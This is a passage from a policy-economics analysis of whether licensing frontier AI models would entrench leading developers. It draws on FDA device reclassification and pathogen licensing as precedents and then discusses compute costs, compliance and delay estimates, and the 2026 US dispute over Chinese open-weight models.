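### What happened when approval became easier

Medical devices allow the opposite test, because the FDA has relaxed its rules for some types and not others. High-risk (Class III) devices usually need clinical evidence before approval, at an average cost of $75 million. The maker of a Class II device normally has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which costs $24 million on average and takes ten months. These averages come from a survey of mostly young companies. Makers of Class I devices generally only register their factories.

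Rogers (2025), in the updated *Regulating the Innovators*, compared device types that the FDA moved to a lower regulatory class with similar types that it did not reclassify. When devices moved from Class III to Class II, the number of new firms entering rose by 600 percent, from about one per device type every ten years to about seven. Patents and new devices increased by 140 to 337 percent, depending on the comparison. Established device makers also moved into these markets, but less than newcomers did.

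Moving devices from Class II to Class I, which usually removes the approval requirement, had a smaller effect on entry. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72 percent, with no clear change among incumbents. The estimated fall in the price of medical procedures using the devices was 32 percent when a language model matched devices to procedures, and about 13 percent when human experts did.

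Inexperienced firms responded most to a move from Class III to Class II. The quarter of firms with the least experience of FDA delays submitted about 850 percent more new devices after the move, compared with 50 percent more for the most experienced quarter. Part of that gap reflects the inexperienced firms' low starting point, but the gap also fits Carpenter's finding and Rogers's model, in which firms learn from each application how to get through the next one faster. In one example, a firm with no experience waits two years and a firm with one earlier product waits one year.

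The effect on safety was mixed. After moves from Class III to Class II, Rogers found no statistically significant change in serious injuries and deaths, though the preferred estimate for hospitalizations showed a rise big enough to matter. After moves from Class II to Class I, hospitalizations fell by 61 to 71 percent. Rogers thinks lawsuits are the main reason for the fall. FDA clearance had given manufacturers a legal defense, and when they lost it, they had more reason to prevent injuries. The improvement was greatest among large companies, which have more to lose in court. In 2015, the FDA deregulated another group of devices whose makers already lacked this defense, and safety did not change.

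These results do not mean that approval is generally useless, because the FDA chose devices that it already considered relatively safe, and it moved only 12 types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Rogers estimated that safety tended to improve only for types that had existed for more than about 30 years when they left Class III, or more than about 63 years when they left Class II. For newer types, the estimates suggested more harm.

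### Licensing research on dangerous pathogens

The American rules on dangerous pathogens are the closest precedent for licensing a dangerous research capability, because they control who may possess something that could cause a disaster, while drug and device rules control products. They also followed an incident that drew attention to the danger, the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

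Before the 2001 anthrax attacks, laboratories had to register only if they shipped or received listed pathogens. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) recounts that when investigators asked which laboratories had anthrax, the government could not give them a complete list. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 barred some groups of people from possessing these pathogens, including anyone convicted of a serious crime. Every laboratory that kept a listed pathogen had to register and allow inspections, and everyone who worked with one needed a government security check.

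Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that officials expected the rules to cover more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year. Just over 400 facilities were registered at the end of 2012. Some safety experts had predicted that the rules would affect only 200 to 250 laboratories, so the lower number doesn't show that the other institutions gave up.

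Delay became a problem almost immediately. The Scientist's *'Select agent' clearances delayed* reported that in October 2003, three weeks before the final deadline, microbiologists asked the government to postpone it because officials had not finished vetting researchers and inspecting laboratories. In November the agencies changed the rules to allow provisional registration and access, according to the Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005). Otherwise, the government's backlog would have forced some scientists to stop work.

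In 2010 Dias and colleagues looked for the effects of these laws in published research on anthrax and Ebola. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules didn't cover. Morse gives their figures for papers per million dollars of research funding.

| | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
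| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* attributed the fall in anthrax papers to the laws, but papers on the control became more expensive too. Relative to the control, the cost of an anthrax paper rose about 3.7 times and that of an Ebola paper about 1.5 times. Morse pointed out that the research itself may have changed, for example by using more animals in high-security laboratories. He has some interest in defending the rules, because he helped design their first version in 1996 and works for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which enforces them. His objection is still a good one, because the government had greatly increased its spending on these diseases and may have paid for more ambitious projects.

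More institutions published research on these pathogens than before, and the field did not become concentrated in a few laboratories. New scientists also entered, though many soon left. Some of them may have been graduate students who finished their degrees. This counts against the idea that licensing a dangerous capability always leaves fewer people and institutions working with it, but the new funding probably helped a lot. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent of the researchers said they had used research funds to pay for security upgrades. Without extra funding, fewer newcomers might have been able to afford them.

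The rules' effect on safety is less clear. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments, but thefts may have been rare without the rules. The anthrax in the letters presumably came from a federal laboratory, and a licensing requirement would not have stopped someone who already worked in a licensed laboratory.

### What carries over to AI models

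A safety license for AI would probably burden developers less than the 1962 law burdened drug companies. Much of that law's burden came from having to prove that drugs worked, and no major AI bill would require a developer to prove that its model is useful before releasing it. In that respect an AI license would be more like the 1938 law, under which companies introduced record numbers of drugs.

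AI regulators might have more discretion than the FDA, though. Drug companies and officials largely agree on how to run a clinical trial, but nobody has an established way to show that a model won't contribute to a catastrophe. The July FRONTIER Act's standard, that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, leaves a lot to the regulator's judgment. A newcomer would struggle to predict whether its model would be approved, and that uncertainty would make investors more reluctant to fund it, even if regulators refused very few models.

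A month's delay also matters more for an AI model than for a drug, because a drug can sell for decades, while competitors may overtake a frontier model within months. If a model has a year before that happens, a three-month review uses up a quarter of that time. But AI reviews should be far shorter than drug development, since testers can run thousands of trials on a model in a day and don't have to wait for patients to recover.

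Companies that officials already know seem likely to have an advantage in AI too. Every developer would be new to an AI regulator at first, but those that signed the White House commitment in September are already arranging audits, and the government has tested some of their models. Officials would soon know these few companies well, while a challenger might apply for the first time years later. AI also has no close equivalent of the patient groups that pressed the FDA to approve a new treatment. Businesses that wanted a cheaper model might lobby for a challenger, but they could keep using the incumbents' models while they waited.

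The device evidence on entry is relevant to AI because inexperienced firms responded most when approval got easier. Rogers's evidence on safety is much less relevant, because frontier models are nowhere near 30 years old and lawsuits may be a poor substitute for approval if a developer could cause more damage than it could pay for.

A license to train AI models could cover a company and its facilities for several years, as a pathogen registration does. A challenger would then face the longest delay only once, rather than with every model. But the government paid for much of the pathogen research it regulated, and it has no comparable plan to fund companies trying to catch up with OpenAI or Anthropic.

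An AI developer can use an unreleased model to help build the next one unless the license also covers internal use, whereas a drug company can't use an unapproved drug to invent another. The company with the strongest unreleased model would gain most from this, so slow approval could hold back the leader's sales while its technical lead grew.

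## How much a license would add to the cost of competing at the AI frontier

Whether a license would stop a challenger depends partly on how much the challenger already has to spend, and at the AI frontier that amount has grown enormously. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, put the cost of training a model on the scale of GPT-4, released in 2023, at more than $100 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $190 million a day, or an annual rate of about $70 billion.

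### Five companies by computing power, two by revenue

Five American companies probably have the most computing power for frontier AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) how many Nvidia H100s would match the computing power of the chips each company used in December 2025, whether owned or rented.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five (%) |
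|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0 |

These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 2,220, the equivalent of 4.5 equal-sized firms. The true figure could be quite different, because the ranges are wide and the calculation leaves out every other developer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that some companies with fewer chips, such as the leading Chinese labs, also have globally competitive models.

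Revenue is more concentrated. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that by August 2026, OpenAI was earning more than $40 billion a year and Anthropic $65 billion. It cites estimates of $175 billion to $200 billion for the whole generative AI market, so the two companies had somewhat more than half of it. Every other company that mainly develops models, including Mistral and the Chinese labs, was below $1 billion when last measured. The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic is less reliable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its own share.

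OpenAI's annualized revenue has since grown to about $50 billion, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that it had been flat for two months and that quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below the company's projections.

### What it costs to compete

Companies rarely publish the cost of a single training run, but OpenAI's budget gives a rough ceiling. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026. In 2025, about half of its computing went to research and training. In 2024, most of its research and training computing went to experiments rather than to the final runs that produce a model. If both patterns hold, OpenAI's final training runs in 2026 will cost less than $12.5 billion in total. One run could plausibly cost a billion dollars or more, and the experiments before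 it cost even more.

The clusters used for these runs cost even more. A one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that price, the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would have cost more than $70 billion to build and equip.

A challenger can rent computing capacity instead of paying to build it, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on rented computing in 2025. OpenAI's capacity averaged very roughly a million H100 equivalents that year, so each cost about $16,000 to rent for the year. At that price, matching the capacity of SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, would cost about $10 billion a year. Rental prices have since risen by about 30 percent, although newer chips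 do more computing per dollar.

### What already keeps challengers out

A challenger could get chips, since the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But it would have to rent them from companies that may compete with it. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the total, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The challenger would probably also pay more than the leaders. Anthropic says in its stock market filing that chips on short contracts cost it "significantly more" than chips on multi-year contracts. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, most of it for computing, and few suppliers would accept a commitment of that size from a company without customers.

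The largest developers can also raise capital far more easily than smaller ones. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). In November it planned to raise another $56 billion to $63 billion by selling 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). It needs the money because its third-quarter operating loss was about $10.9 billion, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026).

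The cost of talent is harder to estimate. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg offered leading researchers enormous pay packages and courted some of them in person. Meta already had money and chips, but in May 2026 Epoch AI still described it as trying to catch up.

Customers may also hesitate to switch. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a business that learns how to adapt one developer's model to its own product. Some of that knowledge is useless with another model, so a challenger has to offer something better or cheaper to win the business over. This result is theoretical, and the size of the effect depends on how much of the knowledge carries over.

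These barriers exist without a license, and they may be growing. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic would have about 80 percent of the world's AI computing power within five years if they started with 20 percent and their capacity kept growing a third faster than the total. It calls this calculation naive. SpaceX has already started renting some of its chips to Anthropic and Google, though it was also expanding its own data centers.

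### What safety rules might cost

The most widely quoted estimates concern the EU AI Act. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites one estimate that compliance could make up as much as 17 percent of an AI system's total cost, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some systems. The 17 percent figure comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission, based on a high-risk system costing about €170,000, such as software for screening job applicants. The study assumed that the company didn't already meet any of the requirements. For a developer that spends $20 billion a year, 17 percent would be $3.4 billion, which is far too much for documents and tests, while €400,000 would be negligible.

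For California's official estimate of what new privacy rules would cost, state economists talked to people in the industry and concluded that each business would need 120 hours in the first year to set up its risk assessments. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* reports that they priced each hour at $56.40, a blend of wages for clerks, compliance officers and lawyers, which comes to about $6,800 per business. The rules could cover as many as 52,326 ordinary businesses, so the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

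An estimate for another California bill, AB 1018, is higher but less reliable. The bill was so broad that the state's water board warned it might cover Excel workbooks. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* put the cost at $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years, based on answers from four large language models that AEI acknowledged varied widely.

California's and New York's frontier AI laws apply their heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). California legislators also cut the maximum penalty under their law from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A company that cared only about money would not spend much to avoid a penalty of that size.

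In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected the cost of complying with a frontier license to be a small fraction of development costs, but gave no figure. He reasoned that only very large companies could afford to train such models, and that these companies already assess risks when they plan a training run.

The calculations below assume that a license would cost a developer $50 million a year. That would pay for 100 specialists at $300,000 each and leave $20 million for outside evaluators, though the staffing and evaluator figures are guesses. The total is more than 80 times the highest yearly figure for AB 1018, but a high assumption seems reasonable because officials badly underestimated the cost of the 1996 meat rule, and a strict license could require measures that paperwork estimates leave out. Belfield's example is protecting models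 from theft by foreign governments. By a RAND scale that he cites, no AI company in 2024 could reliably stop even criminal gangs from stealing its models.

### The license fee

A license that costs $50 million a year would equal 0.25 percent of yearly spending for a company that spends $20 billion, 5 percent for one that spends $1 billion and 50 percent for one that spends $100 million. For Anthropic, which spends $70 billion, it would be 0.07 percent. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, twelve times the yearly cost of the license.

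In the free-entry formula, a 0.25 percent rise in each firm's fixed cost F lowers n + 1, where n is the number of firms, by 0.12 percent, and a 5 percent rise lowers it by 2.4 percent.

A market can't lose a fraction of a firm, so these percentages are easier to read as probabilities. In a market with room for five firms, the formula gives a value between 6 and 7 for n + 1, and a firm leaves only if the license pushes that value below 6. If every value in that range is equally likely, the chance that the license removes a firm is about 1 in 133 when each firm has fixed costs of $20 billion, and about 1 in 7 when each has fixed costs of $1 billion.

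Not all of a developer's spending is fixed, because serving more customers takes more chips. If only half is fixed, the license adds 0.5 percent to F in a market where each company spends $20 billion, and 10 percent where each spends $1 billion. The number of firms plus one then falls by 0.25 percent and 4.7 percent, respectively. The result is more sensitive to the cost of the license than to the share of spending that is fixed. If the license overran its estimate as badly as the meat rule did, it would cost $380 million. With all spending treated as fixed, the number of firms plus one would then fall by less than 1 percent in the $20 billion market and by about 15 percent in the $1 billion market, which would lose roughly one company in five.

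The formula isn't useful for a company with $100 million, because nobody competes at the frontier on that budget. A company that had to spend half of it on a license would probably choose a different business.

### A three-month delay

The cost of waiting for a license depends on how quickly a new model loses its lead. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investment analysis, puts the half-life of benchmark leads at six to twelve months. That is weak evidence, and leads may be shorter, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months.

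Suppose that a model's earnings halve every h months as competitors overtake it, and that they do so whether or not the model is on sale yet. A three-month delay then costs the developer this share of everything the model would have earned:

1 − 2^(−3/h)

The loss is 16 percent with a half-life of twelve months and 29 percent with a half-life of six months. The table is based on each company releasing one major model a year and expecting it to earn back that year's spending.

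| Annual spending | License at $50 million a year (%) | Loss from delay, 12-month half-life | Loss from delay, 6-month half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 billion | 0.07 | $11 billion | $21 billion |
| $20 billion | 0.25 | $3.2 billion | $5.9 billion |
| $1 billion | 5 | $160 million | $290 million |
| $100 million | 50 | $16 million | $29 million |

For every company in the table except the smallest, the delay costs more than the license. The cost of the delay doesn't become negligible for bigger companies, because they have more sales to lose. Entering the delay in the free-entry formula as lower earnings, rather than a higher F, reduces the number of companies plus one by 8 to 16 percent. A market with five companies would lose between about half a company and one company on average, whatever their size.

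These losses assume that competitors don't have to wait. If every developer waits three months, each one's current models stay competitive for longer, and none falls behind the others. Each is still paid later, which costs it 2.4 percent of earnings if its investors expect a return of 10 percent a year, and 4.5 percent if they expect 20 percent. A developer would suffer the full loss only if customers could turn to models that needed no license, or if the regulator approved other companies faster. Drug companies' experience with the FDA shows that slower approval is a realistic danger for newcomers.

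Even when competitors don't wait, the table probably overstates what an established developer would lose. PitchBook points out that switching costs fade more slowly than a lead on benchmarks. Anthropic can keep selling its older models to customers who have built their software around them. A challenger whose first model is waiting for approval has nothing else to sell and still has to pay for the chips it rented to serve customers.

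### Whether a serious challenger would give up

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) repeats the common view that compliance costs can reinforce concentration. Whether this holds for AI depends on the size of the challenger. The newcomer in the earlier approval example spends $500 million on a product that sells for four years, and entering the market is worth $147 million to it. If it must also pay a license fee of $50 million at the start and in each of the four years, the fees add up to $179 million in today's money. The newcomer would then expect to lose $32 million by entering, so the license fee alone would keep it out.

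A challenger that wants to match even the smallest of the five leading developers has to spend much more. If every figure except the fee is twenty times larger, the challenger spends $10 billion and entering is worth $2.9 billion. The license reduces that value by 6 percent, which is unlikely to deter investors who were willing to risk $10 billion. A three-month wait that applies to everyone reduces it by another 20 percent.

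The same challenger could lose up to 23 percent of its earnings before entering stopped being worthwhile. If its competitors didn't have to wait, a delay that cost it 16 percent of its earnings would leave the project profitable, but one that cost 29 percent would not. So compliance costs alone seem unlikely to keep out a company that can already afford the huge amounts of computing power needed to compete, unless the license cost many times more than $50 million. Slow or uneven approval could keep such a company out.

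The entrenchment claim is much stronger for a challenger that plans to compete cheaply. Belfield said that his argument would weaken if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made frontier models less expensive. A company that found a way to build one for $500 million would be the most dangerous competitor the leaders could face, and a $50 million license would hurt it most. The license looks small because chips cost so much, so it would become a bigger barrier as the other barriers fell.

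The fee would therefore most burden companies that spend between about $100 million and $1 billion a year. Mistral and some of the smaller Chinese labs may be in that range, as may new labs that have rich investors but no product yet. At $500 million in revenue, the threshold at which California and New York treat a frontier developer as large, the license would cost 10 percent of revenue. Companies of this size have a small share of sales today, so losing one would hardly change the market shares of OpenAI and Anthropic. It would mainly reduce the chance that a competitor overtakes them with a cheaper method.

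## What a license would mean for open-weight and foreign models

A challenger with enough money can pay a license fee and survive a slow review, but a developer of open-weight models may face conditions that it could not meet at any budget. A closed developer such as Anthropic keeps its model's weights on servers it controls. Every request passes through those servers, so the company can log it, refuse it or switch the model off. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own computers.

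In June, an export order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5. The company couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). They were offline for nearly three weeks (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). If Anthropic had published the weights, it could have closed its own service, but anyone with a copy could have kept using the model.

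### Which conditions an open release could meet

Some of the conditions below are in bills already before Congress, and a stricter license might add the others.

| Condition | Could an open release meet it? |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Yes |
| Pay for audits or insurance | Yes |
| Pass outside tests before release | Yes, but the test may be harder to pass |
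| Protect the weights from theft | Only until release |
| Report serious incidents | Only those the developer hears about |
| Check who the users are | Only the first people to download it |
| Monitor what users do | No, except on the developer's own servers |
| Repair safeguards after release | The developer can publish a new version but can't make anyone install it |
| Prevent modification | No |
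| Suspend or recall the model | No, except on the developer's own servers |

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests that access to the American market could depend on safety tests for every model, including Chinese open-weight ones. Open developers can submit to such tests, but the testers must decide whether to judge a model with or without its safeguards. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China warns that a few thousand dollars of computing can strip the safeguards from a powerful open model. A careful tester would therefore judge an open model by what it can do without safeguards, and a closed model by what it does with them. The same model could then pass as a closed product but fail as an open one. That would be reasonable because the two releases carry different risks, but open developers would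 still face a higher bar.

Preventing modification conflicts with the purpose of an open release. Businesses download weights to train the model further on their own data, and the same technique can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A developer might do better to leave dangerous abilities out of the model than to train it to refuse. In a post for Anthropic, Amodei called research on "modular training strategies" one promising way to make open models safer.

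A license that required monitoring, recall or protection against modification would in effect ban open-weight releases, unless legislators wrote separate terms for them. Developers of open-weight models could stay in business by selling access through their own servers, as OpenAI does. The number of frontier developers might then stay the same while other companies lost the open-weight models they build on.

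### How open models limit the leaders' power

When anyone can run a model, companies that host it compete on price, and a closed developer can't charge much more than its own model's advantage is worth. Suppose running an open model on a task costs c, and the closed model's better work is worth an extra v to the customer. The closed developer can charge at most

c + v

If an open model costs $2 to use and the leader's model is worth $3 more to a customer, the leader can charge that customer up to $5. If a license removes the open model, and the only alternative is a closed model as good as the leader's at $8, the limit rises to $8. The quality gap matters as much as the open model's price, so an open model far behind the leader does little to restrain what the leader charges.

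American companies do switch to save money. Airbnb reportedly chose Alibaba's Qwen over American models for cost and speed (MeriTalk, *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*). But the best open models aren't always cheap. The Chinese company Moonshot priced Kimi K3.1 Pro at half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Competition between closed developers was evidently restraining prices too.

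Open weights also spare a challenger the cost of training a large model from scratch. Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged basing a product on a Moonshot model, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. That let a small company compete with the leaders for programmers' business. But Anysphere still depended on Moonshot for the underlying model, so this didn't make it a frontier developer.

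This dependence is safer in one respect than renting a closed model, because Moonshot can't take back weights that Anysphere already has. But Moonshot can change the terms or refuse to publish the next version. The House committees found that new licenses for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

Open models will probably hold down prices more for routine business tasks than for other work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that they will gain ground in repetitive automation, while closed developers may keep an advantage where they can train on feedback from their own users. If so, a license that stopped open releases would raise prices mainly for routine tasks.

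### The lag and the Chinese lead

Open models now trail the best closed ones closely enough to be serious substitutes. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares scores on an index that combines many tests. For each open model, it finds the first public closed model that had scored at least as high and counts the days since that closed model's release.

| Model, December 3, 2026 | Score | Days behind |
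|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed, American) | 368 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open, Chinese) | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo (open, American) | 323 | 177 |

Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. The lag on any given date therefore depends partly on how recently an open developer has released a model. Epoch AI's average of four months for 2026 is less sensitive to timing. The true gap may be wider, since closed developers have unreleased models and open models seem to do worse on tests their developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at eight to ten months on private benchmarks, compared with four to six on public ones.

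Chinese companies dominate open-weight models. The best American open model was 84 days behind the best Chinese one on Raschka's measure, and a Brookings researcher told Axios of "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese models. A rule against either group would therefore remove most of the other from the American market. American alternatives are improving, but the House committees concluded in November that the United States still had no open model that could compete on both price and performance.

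### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In 2025, Trump administration officials considered restricting Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported four proposals. Officials considered putting Chinese labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist, and making American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. They also considered issuing an official warning about Chinese labs and imposing restrictions under supply-chain powers. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four.

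Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, revived the idea. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". The Little Tech Association, which represents startups, warned that cutting off models available abroad would "entrench incumbents", according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*.

On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face and 18 other companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). It argued that open models create competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as among developers, and asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on them. None of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.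 Axios credited Nvidia's Jensen Huang with leading the effort, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, wrote that Microsoft had shepherded it.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend. By August 2 it had 235 signatories, including Amazon. SpaceX also joined, but Anthropic did not. OpenAI's signature is weak evidence that it wanted more open competition, because a company that opposes "premature" restrictions can still support later ones. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as warning officials about powerful open models, although OpenAI said that Chinese progress was no argument against openness.

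The letter's supporters had commercial interests too. Zhou (2026) pointed out in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that Nvidia gains when more companies run models on its chips. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, a former Commerce Department official called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry", mostly about money and market power.

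Amodei replied on July 27 that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals or hostile governments. Such protection, he wrote, "has never been my goal". He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

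The Decoder relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. That doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei, because controls on chips and distillation restrict Chinese rivals without banning open weights. They could still help Anthropic commercially. By Amodei's account, distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. If the controls worked, that lag would grow, and the leading American companies would have more room to raise prices, even without a license or ban. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), found Anthropic's fears about cyberattacks credible but thought that restricting access might favor large AI companies and wouldn't stop sophisticated attackers.

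The administration retreated after the outcry. Its voluntary testing framework said nothing in it restricted open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Zhou found in mid-October that the government still hadn't put the companies on the Entity List over distillation. Congress was considering narrower rules. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. A Senate defense bill would extend a Pentagon ban to models substantially derived from Chinese ones. Under these rules, a startup that builds on Kimi could lose its government customers, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept theirs.

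### The safety case for restriction

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, which justifies more caution than a closed release needs. A regulator that delays publication can still allow it three months later. Suppose a model causes $10 million of damage a month and officials notice after two months. They could limit the damage to $20 million by withdrawing a closed model, but an open model could cause $240 million over two years unless someone finds a defense.

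The evidence that open models are dangerous grew stronger during 2026. In July, British and American government testers judged Kimi K3 well below other frontier models at hacking, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). By September, an American developer had found that a newer open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House committees cited that finding and public reports that an attacker had breached large South Korean banks with a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. In October, Epoch AI found that a Chinese open model could cheaply turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, according to its *Open-weight models* page.

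The open letter acknowledged that developers can't control released weights, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. This is plausible for software, where a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and fix it. It is less convincing for biology, where Amodei worried that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a vaccine would take years to develop and distribute. He thought tests should settle such questions for each model. The contrast between Kimi K3 and Zhipu's model supports that approach, since a general verdict on open weights in July would have been out of date by September.

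### Moving development and use abroad

An American license would not bind Zhipu or Moonshot in China. Congress could make approval a condition of selling in the United States, but people can download weights without buying anything. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* called an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. Companies can also rename and adapt a model, and the House committees warned that tracing these copies is much harder than finding foreign equipment.

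Large businesses would mostly obey a ban on Chinese open-weight models, because they have lawyers and could lose government contracts, but criminals would not. The ban could therefore remove much of the competition that OpenAI and Anthropic face at home while leaving much of the danger. This is the strongest argument that restricting open models could entrench the leaders without a matching gain in safety. It applies less to a rule that stops an American developer from publishing a model more dangerous than any already available, since no foreign equivalent would be available yet.

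An American challenger could also move abroad to avoid needing a license to train. It would still need advanced chips, and the United States has some control over who can use them. In November, the administration issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rules were aimed at China, but similar ones could apply to a challenger that moved to another country. If the license also covered sales in the United States, the challenger would still need one to sell to American customers.

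China may restrict the supply of open models. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reported that they could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more parameters, a size that Kimi K3 exceeds. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open source (Xinhua, *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies*, 2026) and access through programming interfaces (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Beijing could therefore stop companies from releasing new weights but let them sell access to the same models. American companies would then be unable to build on those weights, even if Congress did nothing. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thought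 in August that China's leaders had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights while the government was still collecting comments on the draft.

A rule that concentrates the American market may do little to concentrate the world market. Suppose the American market is the same size as the rest of the world's. In the United States, two leading developers have 45 and 35 percent of sales, and foreign open models have 20 percent. Abroad, the same developers have 30 and 20 percent, and foreign models have 50 percent. The United States then bans the foreign models, and the two leaders divide those sales in proportion to their existing American shares. For simplicity, all the foreign models count as one firm.

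| Market | Leader A (%) | Leader B (%) | Foreign models (%) | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, before | 45.0 | 35.0 | 20.0 | 3,650 |
| Home, after | 56.3 | 43.8 | 0.0 | about 5,080 |
| World, before | 37.5 | 27.5 | 35.0 | about 3,390 |
| World, after | 43.1 | 31.9 | 25.0 | about 3,500 |

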